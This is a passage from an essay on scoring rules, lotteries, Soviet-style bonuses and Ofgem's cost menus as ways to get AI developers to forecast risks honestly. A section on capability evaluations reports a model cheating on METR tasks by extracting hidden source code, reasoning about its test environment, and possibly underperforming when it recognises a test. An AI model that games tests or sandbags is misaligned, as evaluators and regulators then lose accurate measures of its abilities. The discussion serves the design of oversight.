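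A flat fee for refusals would help with the decision but not with the forecast, because the evaluator would get the same fee whether it stated 30% or 90%. Othman and Sandholm showed more generally in 2010 that no scoring rule can make a full set of honest forecasts strictly the best choice if the decision-maker picks an option by a fixed rule and sees only what follows from that option.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees with the wind forecast but believes solar's chance is one-third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever investment it makes. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because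 the expert hasn't improved that forecast. If the expert reports one-third for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays for the corrected forecast. The expert has no other interest in solar and wants the company to choose it only because of that payment.

### Releasing some refused models at random

Chen and colleagues propose giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. A regulator could release every model with a stated risk of 10% or less and hold a lottery that gives each of the others a 5% chance of release. If a model is released by lottery, the regulator multiplies its forecaster's score by 20. The independent evaluator that states 30% then has a 5% chance of a payment averaging 20 × $790,000, so its expected payment is $790,000. Stating 10% has an expected payment of $750,000, so the honest forecast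 again earns more.

The regulator can choose the odds after seeing the forecasts, as long as the forecasters trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery is unavoidable when several experts forecast in a market. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they are too rare to be of much use.

These occasional releases of dangerous models are costly. If a model has a 30% risk of causing the harm once released, and a 5% chance of being released despite a refusal, each refusal carries a 1.5% chance of the harm. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the average cost is $150 million per refused model, and after 20 such refusals the chance of at least one harmful event is about 26%. The regulator could cut the chance of release to one in 1,000, but it would then have to multiply the score by 1,000.

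The regulator would also have to go through with the release. If the lottery picks a dangerous model, the regulator has a strong reason to cancel, and Chen and colleagues concede that choosing at random is "possibly noncredible". Forecasters who expect the regulator to cancel don't expect their forecasts of high risk to be scored, so the payment again gives them no reason to make those forecasts honestly. It would be hard to find a legislature willing to bind a regulator to such a lottery when people could die as a result.

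Lovén and colleagues point out that the lottery doesn't offset the developer's own stake in release either. The fictional developer would have a 5% chance of getting its $1 billion if it stated 30%, but would be certain to get it if it stated 10%. A regulator that knew the stake could fix this by combining the lottery with Boutilier's $1 billion charge on release. But if the regulator underestimated the stake by $200 million, it would need a scale of $4.75 billion to keep this developer honest, and the payment after a lottery release could reach 20 times that, or $95 billion.

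*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes running the lottery through tradable contracts, which would at least settle who is liable. When the model has a 5% chance of release, a contract would pay $20 if the model is released and causes the harm, and nothing otherwise. If a released model has a 30% chance of causing the harm, the contract is worth 5% × 30% × $20, or 30 cents. Traders pay in advance and can't lose more than they paid, so nobody has to collect from a bankrupt forecaster. However, they lose the whole price whenever the regulator refuses the model, even if their forecast was good, and the seller has to be able to cover the rare large payout.

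Random selection makes more sense for tests than for releases. Chen and colleagues compare their method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. A regulator could similarly ask a developer to forecast the results of 100 expensive safety tests, run five chosen at random, and multiply the scores for those five forecasts by 20. This doesn't require releasing a model, but the developer is then forecasting test results, which may not predict real-world harm well.

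### Asking for a recommendation

A regulator that won't randomize its decisions can ask which option is best instead of what would happen under each one. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a percentage of the profit from the option it recommends. Suppose the regulator thinks a harmless release is worth $2 billion to the public and a harmful one costs it $18 billion, so release is worthwhile if the risk of harm is below 10%. An adviser with a 1% share gains $20 million from a harmless release and loses $180 million from a harmful one. It will recommend release exactly when it believes the risk is below 10%, and the regulator never has to observe what a refused model would have done.

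The regulator may want to know more than yes or no. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that if the regulator always follows the developer's recommendation, it can reward the developer for honestly reporting the best option and that option's expected value, but not for any other detail of what might happen.

A reward for accuracy makes predictable options attractive. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, and another is certain to lead to one bad outcome. An expert paid by the quadratic rule would recommend the bad option, because they can forecast its result perfectly.

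According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, giving or selling the expert shares in the project does work. If the price rises with each share, the expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than the expert thinks it is worth, so the number bought reveals the project's expected value. The probability of harm can be worked out from that value when the only question is whether one specified harm will happen, but not when several harms are possible. A 2% chance of a $50 billion disaster and a certain loss of $1 billion have the same expected cost, so the expert has no strict incentive to say which of them it expects, although an emergency service would prepare for them very differently. An expert that recommends refusal reveals only that it thinks release is worse than refusal.

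### Adding forecasters who have no stake

None of these schemes works well when the developer has a large stake of uncertain size in the decision, so a regulator might also ask for forecasts from people with no stake. These forecasters may still want to influence the decision to improve their scores, like the evaluator that understated a risk to get paid. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a way to prevent this by making forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses.

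Suppose two evaluators both believe the chance of harm is 30%, and each receives its own quadratic score minus the other's. If both are honest, the regulator refuses the model and neither gets anything. If one says 10% and the regulator releases the model because of that forecast, that evaluator expects to lose $40,000 to the other. In a toy environment, AI models trained with this kind of competition didn't learn to make forecasts that steer events, even where steering would otherwise have been rewarded. The competition also stopped models that had already learned to steer, and did so faster and more fully than just removing the reward for steering. But it cancels only the stake in the decision that the score itself creates, so a developer competing against an evaluator would still accept a $40,000 loss to get its $1 billion.

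Rewarding outside critics is also difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when several experts advise on a decision, the scheme should not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure may want the regulator to approve a bad project. A critic who had bet that a model would cause harm would have a reason to keep quiet about its dangers until its release.

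Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study decisions in which some forecasters have stakes and the decision-maker knows only an upper limit on the total size of those stakes. They prove that no finite budget for payments can then guarantee the right decision. The distortion grows at least in proportion to the stakes divided by the budget, but shrinks as the number of forecasters rises.

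Under the rule that approves a model with probability 1 − *r*, adding forecasters without stakes reduces the effect of the developer's bias. With a score of $25 billion and a stake of $1 billion, the fictional developer stated 28% when it believed 30%. If the regulator instead uses the average forecast of the developer and nine evaluators without stakes, and divides the same $25 billion equally among the ten, the developer still understates its forecast by two points, because its influence and its share of the score have both fallen to a tenth. But this lowers the average by only 0.2 points.

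This protection makes the average forecast less accurate if the evaluators know less than the developer. Suppose they know only that the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, so they all state 17.5%. If the chance is actually 30%, the average is about 18.6%, more than 11 points too low, and almost none of that error comes from the developer's lie. The evaluators are useful only if they can see the unreleased model and the failed tests, and splitting a fixed budget ten ways gives each one less reason to study them.

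Wüthrich and colleagues get closest to the theoretical minimum with a scheme that, like Boutilier's, concentrates rewards where a forecast most affects the decision. The scheme raised a lender's profit in a simulation based on data from a study of loans in Uganda. But their formula squares the slope of the decision rule, so a rule that switches abruptly from approval to refusal at 10% is much easier to manipulate than one that responds gradually.

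Evaluators who start without a stake can acquire one if the developer bribes them. In this case a finite budget can be enough, because the developer will stop paying bribes once they cost more than they bring in. The model assumes that the briber pays in proportion to the final decision, including the part that would have gone its way without a bribe, so even a small bribe is expensive for what it achieves. With ten evaluators, a $1 billion stake and the gradual approval rule, the formula gives a necessary budget of very roughly $100 million, but it omits constants that could change the figure a good deal. Evaluators who hope for the developer's next contract are a harder case, because the developer doesn't have to pay anything extra for their goodwill.

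## Forecasts of an outcome the developer can change

A developer can improve its score by changing the outcome it forecasts instead of by learning more. Boutilier's weather forecaster can lie about the rain but has no way to affect whether it falls.

### What certainty is worth

Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster who believes the chance is *p* receives, on average, *w* × *p*(1 − *p*) less than the maximum payment. This shortfall peaks at 0.25*w* when *p* is 50% and is zero when the outcome is certain. If *w* is $1 billion, a developer that honestly forecasts 50% would therefore spend up to $250 million to make the result certain, and it could earn the maximum payment with either result.

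The fictional developer believes the risk of harm is 30%, so it has a shortfall of $210 million, which it can recover by making either safety or harm certain. For small changes in risk, the payments at least favor safety, since cutting the risk from 30% to 29% earns the developer about $4 million and raising it to 31% costs it about as much.

A developer would often lose more from a disaster than it could gain from the score by causing one. If the disaster would cost it $5 billion, raising the probability from 30% to 100% would gain it $210 million but add $3.5 billion to its expected losses. But a company may lose very little by missing a technical milestone or failing a test, so forecasts of those outcomes are easier to manipulate.

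Raising the scale of the score to outweigh the value of release makes this problem worse. At the $400 billion scale used for the shifted release limit, a developer that believes the risk is 5% has a shortfall of $19 billion. It would pay up to that much to remove the remaining risk, even if the harm would cost far less.

In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) study a worker who forecasts whether she will take a photo by day or at night. She prefers day if it is sunny and night if it rains, and has no preference if it is cloudy. A reward for accuracy leads her to choose day when it is cloudy too, because that makes her more predictable. In their example, the maximum reward is 5 units, the chance of rain is 10%, and when it rains, working at night is worth 8 units more to her than working by day. If the maximum reward were 9 units, she would work by day even in the rain.

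The worker's forecasts are still accurate. Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, her best forecast matches how she will then choose to behave. They also show that she never gives up more than the value of the maximum reward by changing her behaviour. However, that limit covers only her own loss, and a developer that changes its behaviour could do harm to other people that far exceeds the payment.

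*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar problem with deadlines. A company rewards a manager for accurately forecasting when a task will be finished, and the worker for finishing early relative to that forecast. Both can do well if the manager names a late date and the worker slows down to finish exactly on that date. Bacon and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for speed that is large enough to make slowing down unprofitable. If OpenAI were paid only for the accuracy of its March 2028 target, it would have a reason to hold back a system that was ready in 2027.

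### How a developer can influence the result

The simplest way for a developer to change the outcome is to move a training run or a release to the other side of a deadline. Companies have many legitimate reasons for delays. OpenAI, for example, cited Astra's cyber capabilities when it restricted its work on the model in August. An outsider would struggle to tell a decision like that from a delay meant to win a payment.

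A developer can also put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Test results depend on the prompts, the tools, the computing time and the number of attempts. A developer that wants a low score can stop looking for a better method, without falsifying anything.

Test conditions alone can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official conditions. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and had it summarise long histories instead of losing the oldest part. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

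It is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One success is enough if the model didn't cheat, but a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right settings. The model might also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, although that doesn't show that it underperformed.

A developer that is paid if its model has an ability must demonstrate it, but one that is paid if the ability is absent can collect the payment by making less effort to find it. A contract that pays for absence should at least require a search by people who gain from finding the ability, such as a team that has the same access as the developer and earns a bounty if it succeeds. Even then, a failed search shows only that the team could not find the ability with the time and budget it had.

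### Never paying more for a worse outcome

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for payments that reward accuracy without rewarding sabotage. They call such schemes principal-aligned, where "principal" is the economists' term for the party that wants the forecast. The basic condition is that the forecaster must never be paid more for an outcome the principal likes less, whatever it has reported.

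The quadratic rule breaks this condition whenever the stated chance of harm is above 50%, because the harm then pays more than its absence. A regulator can fix this by adding a bonus of *w* if the harm doesn't happen. The bonus is the same for every forecast, so honesty is still the best strategy. The payments become

*w*(2 − *r*²) if there is no harm, and *w*(2*r* − *r*²) if there is.

The payment if no harm occurs exceeds the payment if harm occurs by 2*w*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the reported probability of harm, and this difference is never negative. With *w* at $1 billion, the fictional developer expects $1.49 billion if it honestly reports 30%. That rises to $2 billion if it makes the model perfectly safe and falls to $1 billion if it makes the harm certain.

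The drawback is that the maximum payment has doubled. The regulator could charge the developer *w* for harm instead of paying a bonus for safety, but limited liability would weaken that charge for the worst harms.

Protecting against sabotage costs more when there are several forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the principal has to pay a multiple of what an unprotected scheme would pay, and that this multiple grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. In an ordinary market, forecasters can be paid from one pool of money because one person's gain is another's loss, but somebody then usually gains from the bad outcome. To protect against sabotage by any of ten forecasters, the principal may have to give each a separate reward for safety.

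The competition in *Joint Scoring Rules* has the same weakness if the developer can act in secret. Suppose an evaluator states 30%, and the developer receives its own score minus the evaluator's. With *w* at $1 billion, the developer gains $90 million if it secretly makes its model safe and forecasts 0%, but $490 million if it secretly makes the harm certain and forecasts 100%, because the evaluator's forecast is further from 100% than from 0%.

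As Oka and colleagues point out, Shi and colleagues also assume that the forecaster cares only about the payment. A developer with a $1 billion release at stake also cares about the release. The regulator must also know which outcome it prefers. This is easy for a cyberattack but harder for a milestone such as an automated AI researcher, which a government might both want and fear. Shi and colleagues extend their results to principals with uncertain preferences, but a similar overpayment remains.

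### When publishing a forecast changes the odds

A developer may change the odds of an outcome just by publishing its forecast. Forecasting a breakthrough can attract money and staff that make the breakthrough more likely, while forecasting an attack can prompt potential victims to protect themselves.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out what happens when the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it moves by a share α of the distance, and α is less than one half, the best report under the quadratic rule is

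*p* − α(1 − 2*p*)/(2 − 4α),

unless that falls outside the range from 0% to 100%. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% and α is one-fifth. The developer does best by reporting about 23%, which brings the actual chance down to about 29%. If the chance were 70%, it would report about 77%. Either way, it gains by making the outcome more predictable.

The direction of the distortion depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan also considers a case in which extreme forecasts push the outcome back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. Forecasters then shift their reports towards 50%. A regulator that doesn't know how the public will respond can't tell which way to correct the forecast.

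In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once everyone has reacted to it. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about those reactions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. In Chan's example with α at one-fifth, the reported forecast can differ from the actual chance by up to ten percentage points. A developer whose honest forecast is 12.5% would report 0%, and the actual chance would then be 10%.

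Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual sets of probabilities. The models were simple, so the results show that large errors are possible, but not how large a real developer's errors would be.

With only two outcomes, the regulator can choose a scoring rule that brings the forecaster's best report as close to honest as it likes, if it knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the odds. But such a rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecaster who might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

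Some situations have several honest forecasts. In one example, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The quadratic rule pays the same expected amount for 10% as for 90%, so a forecaster choosing between those two has no financial reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run less likely.

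Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and auditing them, with an expected penalty that grows with the size of the misreport. The forecaster then gains nothing by changing the outcome. An auditor could compare a developer's published forecast with its internal emails and risk estimates. Chan acknowledges that the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one.

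### The same model can pass or fail

A contract also has to define what it measures. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

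METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as robust.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

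Suppose one contract pays if GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is at least 24 hours, and another pays if Astra scores at least 80%.

| Measurement | Condition | Result | Does the contract pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Cheating attempts are discarded | 71 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |
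| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | Yes |

Each side could defend the result it prefers. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products, while ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including TNW, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness.

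Besides naming the harness, a contract should fix the reasoning setting, because Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize asked it to do. The contract should also fix the set of tasks, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the test date. If it leaves these terms open, the parties may end up in a dispute like the familiar ones over milestone payments in company takeovers.

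Even a precise rule can leave it uncertain whether the outcome occurred. The 95% confidence interval around METR's estimate of 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, so it includes the 24-hour threshold. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The parties could agree to use the central estimate, but a payment of hundreds of millions of dollars might then depend on a few tasks. A payment that rises gradually with the measured horizon would reduce the reward for pushing the result just over a threshold.

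Counting cheating as failure also gives a developer that is paid for a low time horizon less reason to train its model not to cheat, since each detected attempt lowers the result. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the contract should specify those too.

### Who could settle the contract

METR has the technical skill to settle such a contract, but it did not have enough independence when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be only about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

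METR's own measurement was so uncertain that it also relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Using OpenAI's scores is reasonable in a research report but awkward if OpenAI gets paid when the answer is no.

ARC Prize would be a better choice for a contract about ARC-AGI-3 scores. It runs the test itself, keeps some of the games private and publishes its testing code and policy. Its Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so repeating a disputed test would be cheap compared with the payment. But ARC Prize says its games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and a high score would be little evidence of whether a model could carry out a damaging cyberattack.

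For a contract about dangerous capabilities, the regulator could appoint and pay an evaluator such as METR. Before anyone knew the result, the developer would have to promise access to the final model and its raw reasoning, and give up any right to block publication of the finding that decides the payment. The evaluator could still keep technical secrets confidential. If the developer withheld access, the contract should settle against the developer, which could otherwise avoid an expected loss by making the test impossible.

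## Bonuses for both forecast and result: Soviet factories and British networks

The quadratic rule described earlier pays for a probability, but a regulator may want a forecast of a quantity, such as the score a developer's next model will get on a fixed test. Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory output. They paid managers a bonus for beating a target, so managers understated what their factories could produce and received targets that were easy to beat. From 1971 the planners let each factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on both the target and the output. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out what a manager would do under this scheme.

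### How the bonus works

The planners start by naming a tentative target *T*, a bonus *B* for meeting it, and three rates, α, β and γ. The manager then chooses a target *f*. The planned bonus rises by β for every unit by which *f* exceeds *T*, and falls by β for every unit below. Once the factory has produced its output *y*, the manager receives

*B* + β(*f* − *T*) + α(*y* − *f*) if output is at least *f*, and

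*B* + β(*f* − *T*) − γ(*f* − *y*) if it is less.

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. The manager then earns more for a unit that was promised and delivered than for one that was delivered but not promised, and loses more for a unit that was promised but not delivered than the promise earned.

Suppose a regulator uses this bonus to get a developer's forecast of a test score. It sets α, β and γ at $0.2 million, $0.5 million and $0.8 million per point. For simplicity, *B* and *T* are zero.

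| Forecast | Payment if the score is 50 | Payment if the score is 60 | Payment if the score is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $25 million | $27 million | $29 million |
| 60 | $22 million | $30 million | $32 million |
| 70 | $19 million | $27 million | $35 million |

In each column, the forecast that matches the score pays the most, so a developer that knew its score would state it. A developer that is unsure has to weigh the two possible errors. Raising the forecast by one point gains it β − α if the score turns out higher than the forecast, because a surprise point becomes a promised one. It loses γ − β if the score falls short. If *F* is the developer's probability of falling short, raising the forecast pays as long as

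(β − α)(1 − *F*) > (γ − β)*F*.

The two sides are equal when

*F* = (β − α)/(γ − α).

The developer's best forecast is therefore a quantile, the score that it thinks its result has a given probability, *F*, of falling below. With rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, *F* is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half, so the developer forecasts its median, the score it thinks it is as likely to beat as to miss.

A regulator preparing for a dangerous capability might prefer a score that the model has only a 10% chance of beating. It can get one by raising β to 0.74, which makes *F* equal to 0.9. It can use a second contract, with β at 0.26, to get the score that the model has a 90% chance of beating. The regulator needs both scores to learn how uncertain the developer is, because a median of 60 could come from a developer that is sure of scoring 60 or from one that thinks anything from 40 to 80 is equally likely.

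The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. At those minimums, the manager also forecasts the median. Weitzman thought the rates should instead reflect what accuracy was worth to the economy. β would be the value of a promised unit, α the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ the loss from an unexpected one-unit shortfall, which is high for a part that many other factories are waiting for. He found no evidence that the planners had set the rates this way.

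The bonus also pays for higher output, which suits a factory but not a dangerous capability. To remove that reward, a regulator could subtract $0.8 million for every point the model scores. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so the median remains the best forecast, and a higher score never earns the developer more. But the developer would lose $0.6 million for every point the model scores above the forecast, which gives it a reason to hold the score down.

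### When a high forecast is worth money

Suppose the developer thinks every score from 40 to 80 is equally likely. It expects $27 million if it forecasts 60 and $26.25 million if it forecasts 70. Now suppose that a higher forecast also impresses investors, and that their favour is worth *s* to the developer for each point forecast, whatever the model later scores. A promised point then earns β + *s*, and the developer's best forecast moves to

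*F* = (β + *s* − α)/(γ − α).

With *s* at $0.15 million, *F* is 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75, so the developer forecasts its 75th percentile, a score of 70. When *s* reaches $0.3 million, *F* is 1, and the developer loses nothing by forecasting scores above 80, which it knows it can't achieve. If *s* is any higher, each extra point forecast earns more than the penalty takes away, so the developer would forecast 100 on a test marked out of 100.

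This happens because the penalty for each missed point is always the same. A penalty that grew with the square of the error would eventually outweigh any fixed gain per point.

A regulator that knows *s* can subtract it from β, as Boutilier's rule deducts the forecaster's gain from a decision. If it doesn't know *s*, it can raise all three rates. With rates ten times as large, an outside gain of $0.15 million per point moves the forecast only from the 50th to the 52.5th percentile. Setting a tentative target near the expected score keeps the total payment down, because the developer then earns β only on the difference.

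Raising the rates works less well when the developer has a stake in a release decision. Suppose the regulator releases only models with a forecast score of 50 or less, and release is worth $1 billion to the developer. The developer whose median is 60 would lose only $750,000 on average by stating 50. To deter that lie, the regulator would have to multiply the rates by more than 1,300.

Weitzman also showed that a cautious manager sets a lower target than the formula predicts, and planners can't tell how much lower unless they know how cautious the manager is. Snowberger (1977), in a comment also called *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to managers who dislike risk and to targets that planners revise based on past results.

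Effort can move the target in the other direction. If the developer can make up a missing point by spending $0.6 million, it would rather do that than pay the $0.8 million penalty. In Weitzman's formula, 0.6 then replaces γ, *F* becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.4, and the developer forecasts 70 and works to reach it. Planners benefit because they can rely on the promised output. For an AI regulator, this extra effort would be useful if the score measured the reliability of safeguards, but not if it measured skill at cyberattacks.

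### The ratchet effect

Weitzman's formulas treat each period on its own, but planners tended to base a factory's next target on its latest output. Economists call this the ratchet effect because good results push later targets up.

If the planners set next year's tentative target equal to this year's output and keep the same rates, each extra unit produced this year raises that target by one and cuts next year's bonus by 0.5. A unit the manager promised earns 0.5 this year, which cancels the loss. An unpromised unit earns only 0.2, for a net loss of 0.3, so a manager who has produced the promised amount would do best to stop there.

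The 1971 reform tried to prevent this by fixing the targets and rates for a whole five-year plan, and Weitzman thought that the long delay made the problem much less acute. But it also makes output just before a new plan matter more to the manager. If planners base all five new targets on output in the last year of the old plan, one extra unit in that year costs the manager 0.5 in each of the next five years. An AI regulator that used each model's score to set the next model's starting point would benefit less from delay, because developers release new models so often.

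The reform was compulsory for every enterprise, but little is known about how it worked in practice. Weitzman had seen occasional reports that factories struggled to understand the procedure and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply the formula after unforeseen events. The instructions vaguely allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had previously adjusted incentive schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgment until there was more evidence. University lecture slides by Grigoriadis state flatly that it did not work because planners raised the next target, but the slides are a teaching summary, not a study of factory records.

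The same behaviour occurs outside planned economies. *The impact of performance targets on managerial behaviour* lists ten common problems with sales targets. The first is that people avoid doing too well when that would make next year's target much harder.

One answer is to drop targets from the pay formula. Jensen (2003) argues that managers have no reason to lie or withhold information if their pay rises in a straight line with results. He believes that fixing the problems caused by budget targets could easily bring large productivity gains, sometimes as much as 50% to 100%, but concedes that the evidence on their costs is not extensive. His remedy removes the reward for a false forecast without adding one for a true forecast. Weitzman had considered something similar and rejected it for planned economies, where other factories need to know in advance what they will receive. A regulator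 that has to prepare for a model before it exists also needs information in advance.

### Salespeople and students

Companies face the planners' problem when they ask salespeople how much they expect to sell. In 1978, Jacob Gonik described a scheme at IBM Brazil that based salespeople's bonuses on both their own forecasts and their sales. According to *Salesforce incentives, market information, and production/inventory planning*, Gonik's is perhaps the best-known scheme for getting salespeople both to share what they know and to work hard, and he put it into practice himself. But one company's account of its own scheme is weak evidence, because it doesn't show what those salespeople would have forecast under ordinary pay.

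Laboratory experiments can make that comparison. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) reports on 104 accounting students who were paid to translate numbers into letters. Six correct translations counted as one unit. The students worked in five rounds of three minutes each, and before each round they set a budget for how many units they would produce.

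The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a version of the Soviet bonus. It paid $0.10 for each unit in the budget and $0.05 for each unit above it, and deducted $0.15 for each unit of shortfall. These rates again make the median the best forecast. The other 52 students received $1.35 a round plus $0.05 for every unit above their budget, so they could earn the most by setting a budget of zero.

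In the last round, students on the Soviet-style bonus set budgets on average 3.6% below their expected output, compared with 41.1% for the other group. The researchers estimated expected output as each student's average over the two previous rounds. The bonus therefore worked as the theory predicted, at least when a few dollars were at stake and nobody outside the experiment cared about the forecast.

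The students who were paid to understate also earned less than they could have, because the most profitable budget for them was 100% below expected output. Their instructions said that the fictional company wanted budgets to match forecasts, and many seem to have taken this seriously. Afterwards, 65% of them agreed to some extent that setting a budget far below the forecast would have been unethical, compared with 35% of the students on the Soviet-style bonus.

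Paying for honesty may therefore make people less inclined to see a false forecast as wrong. This would matter if a payment too small to outweigh an AI developer's stake also weakened the moral objections of the staff who prepare the forecast. The experiment didn't test that, since the students who found understating more acceptable did very little of it.

An earlier experiment by Chow et al. varied whether the superior knew how much the subordinate could produce. The truth-inducing bonus made subordinates understate their capacity less only when the superior did not know it. A regulator that can't see an unreleased model is in the same position, but the bonus adds little if the regulator can find out for itself what the model can do.

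Despite these results, companies in market economies rarely use such bonuses, as Hobson and colleagues note. McKinsey's *A better procurement incentive model* suggests that the scheme's Soviet origin may be one reason, and recommends a modified version for purchasing departments.

### A menu for British energy networks

Weitzman suggested using his scheme when a government pays a contractor's costs, for example to build a test reactor. The contractor knows the likely cost best, but if it keeps part of any saving, it has a reason to overstate that cost. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has the same problem with the companies that run gas pipes and power lines. Ofgem sets how much each company may spend over several years and lets the company keep a share of anything it saves, so a company gains by overstating what it needs.

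From 2004 Ofgem used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. A menu is a set of contracts designed so that the informed party's choice among them reveals what it knows. Each company chose by submitting a cost forecast, which Ofgem compared with its own estimate of efficient costs. The comparison determined how much the company could spend, what share of any saving or overspend it would keep or bear, and its upfront reward or penalty.

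The table shows part of the menu that Ofgem used for local electricity networks in an eight-year settlement it finalised in 2014. It comes from *British Gas Trading Limited*, a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority on an appeal against that settlement. Ofgem's own estimate is 100, and the amounts are in millions of pounds per £100 million of that estimate.

| Company's forecast | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
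|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed spending | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Share of savings or overspend | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Upfront reward or penalty | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Total if the company spends 90 | 7.95 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Total if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Total if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |
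| Total if it spends 130 | −18.1 | −16.3 | −15.1 | −14.3 | −14.1 |

If a company expects to spend 100 but forecasts 120, Ofgem lets it spend 105, and the company keeps half of the 5 it saves. After the upfront penalty of 1.8, it is left with 0.7, whereas an honest forecast would have earned it 1.7.

A company that expects to spend 120 would do worse by copying that forecast of 100. It would overspend by 20 and bear 60% of that, or 12, for a total of −10.3 after the upfront reward. With an honest forecast of 120, it would overspend by 15, bear half of that and pay the penalty, for a total of −9.3. In every row, the highest total is in the column that matches actual spending, so a company with high costs is still worse off than one with low costs, but it does best by forecasting honestly.

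The upfront payment makes an honest forecast the company's best choice under the menu. By the CMA's figures, without that payment a company that expected to spend 100 would do best by forecasting 130, the highest forecast in the table, and would gain 3.4.

This menu is a version of the quadratic rule, because each total equals an amount that depends only on actual spending, minus 0.0025 times the square of the gap between forecast and spending. A company that wants to maximize its average profit should therefore forecast the average cost it expects, whereas the Soviet bonus rewards forecasting a median or another quantile. Like other versions of the rule, the menu penalizes small lies lightly. Exaggerating by 10% costs a company only about £250,000 per £100 million.

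### Whether the forecasts became accurate

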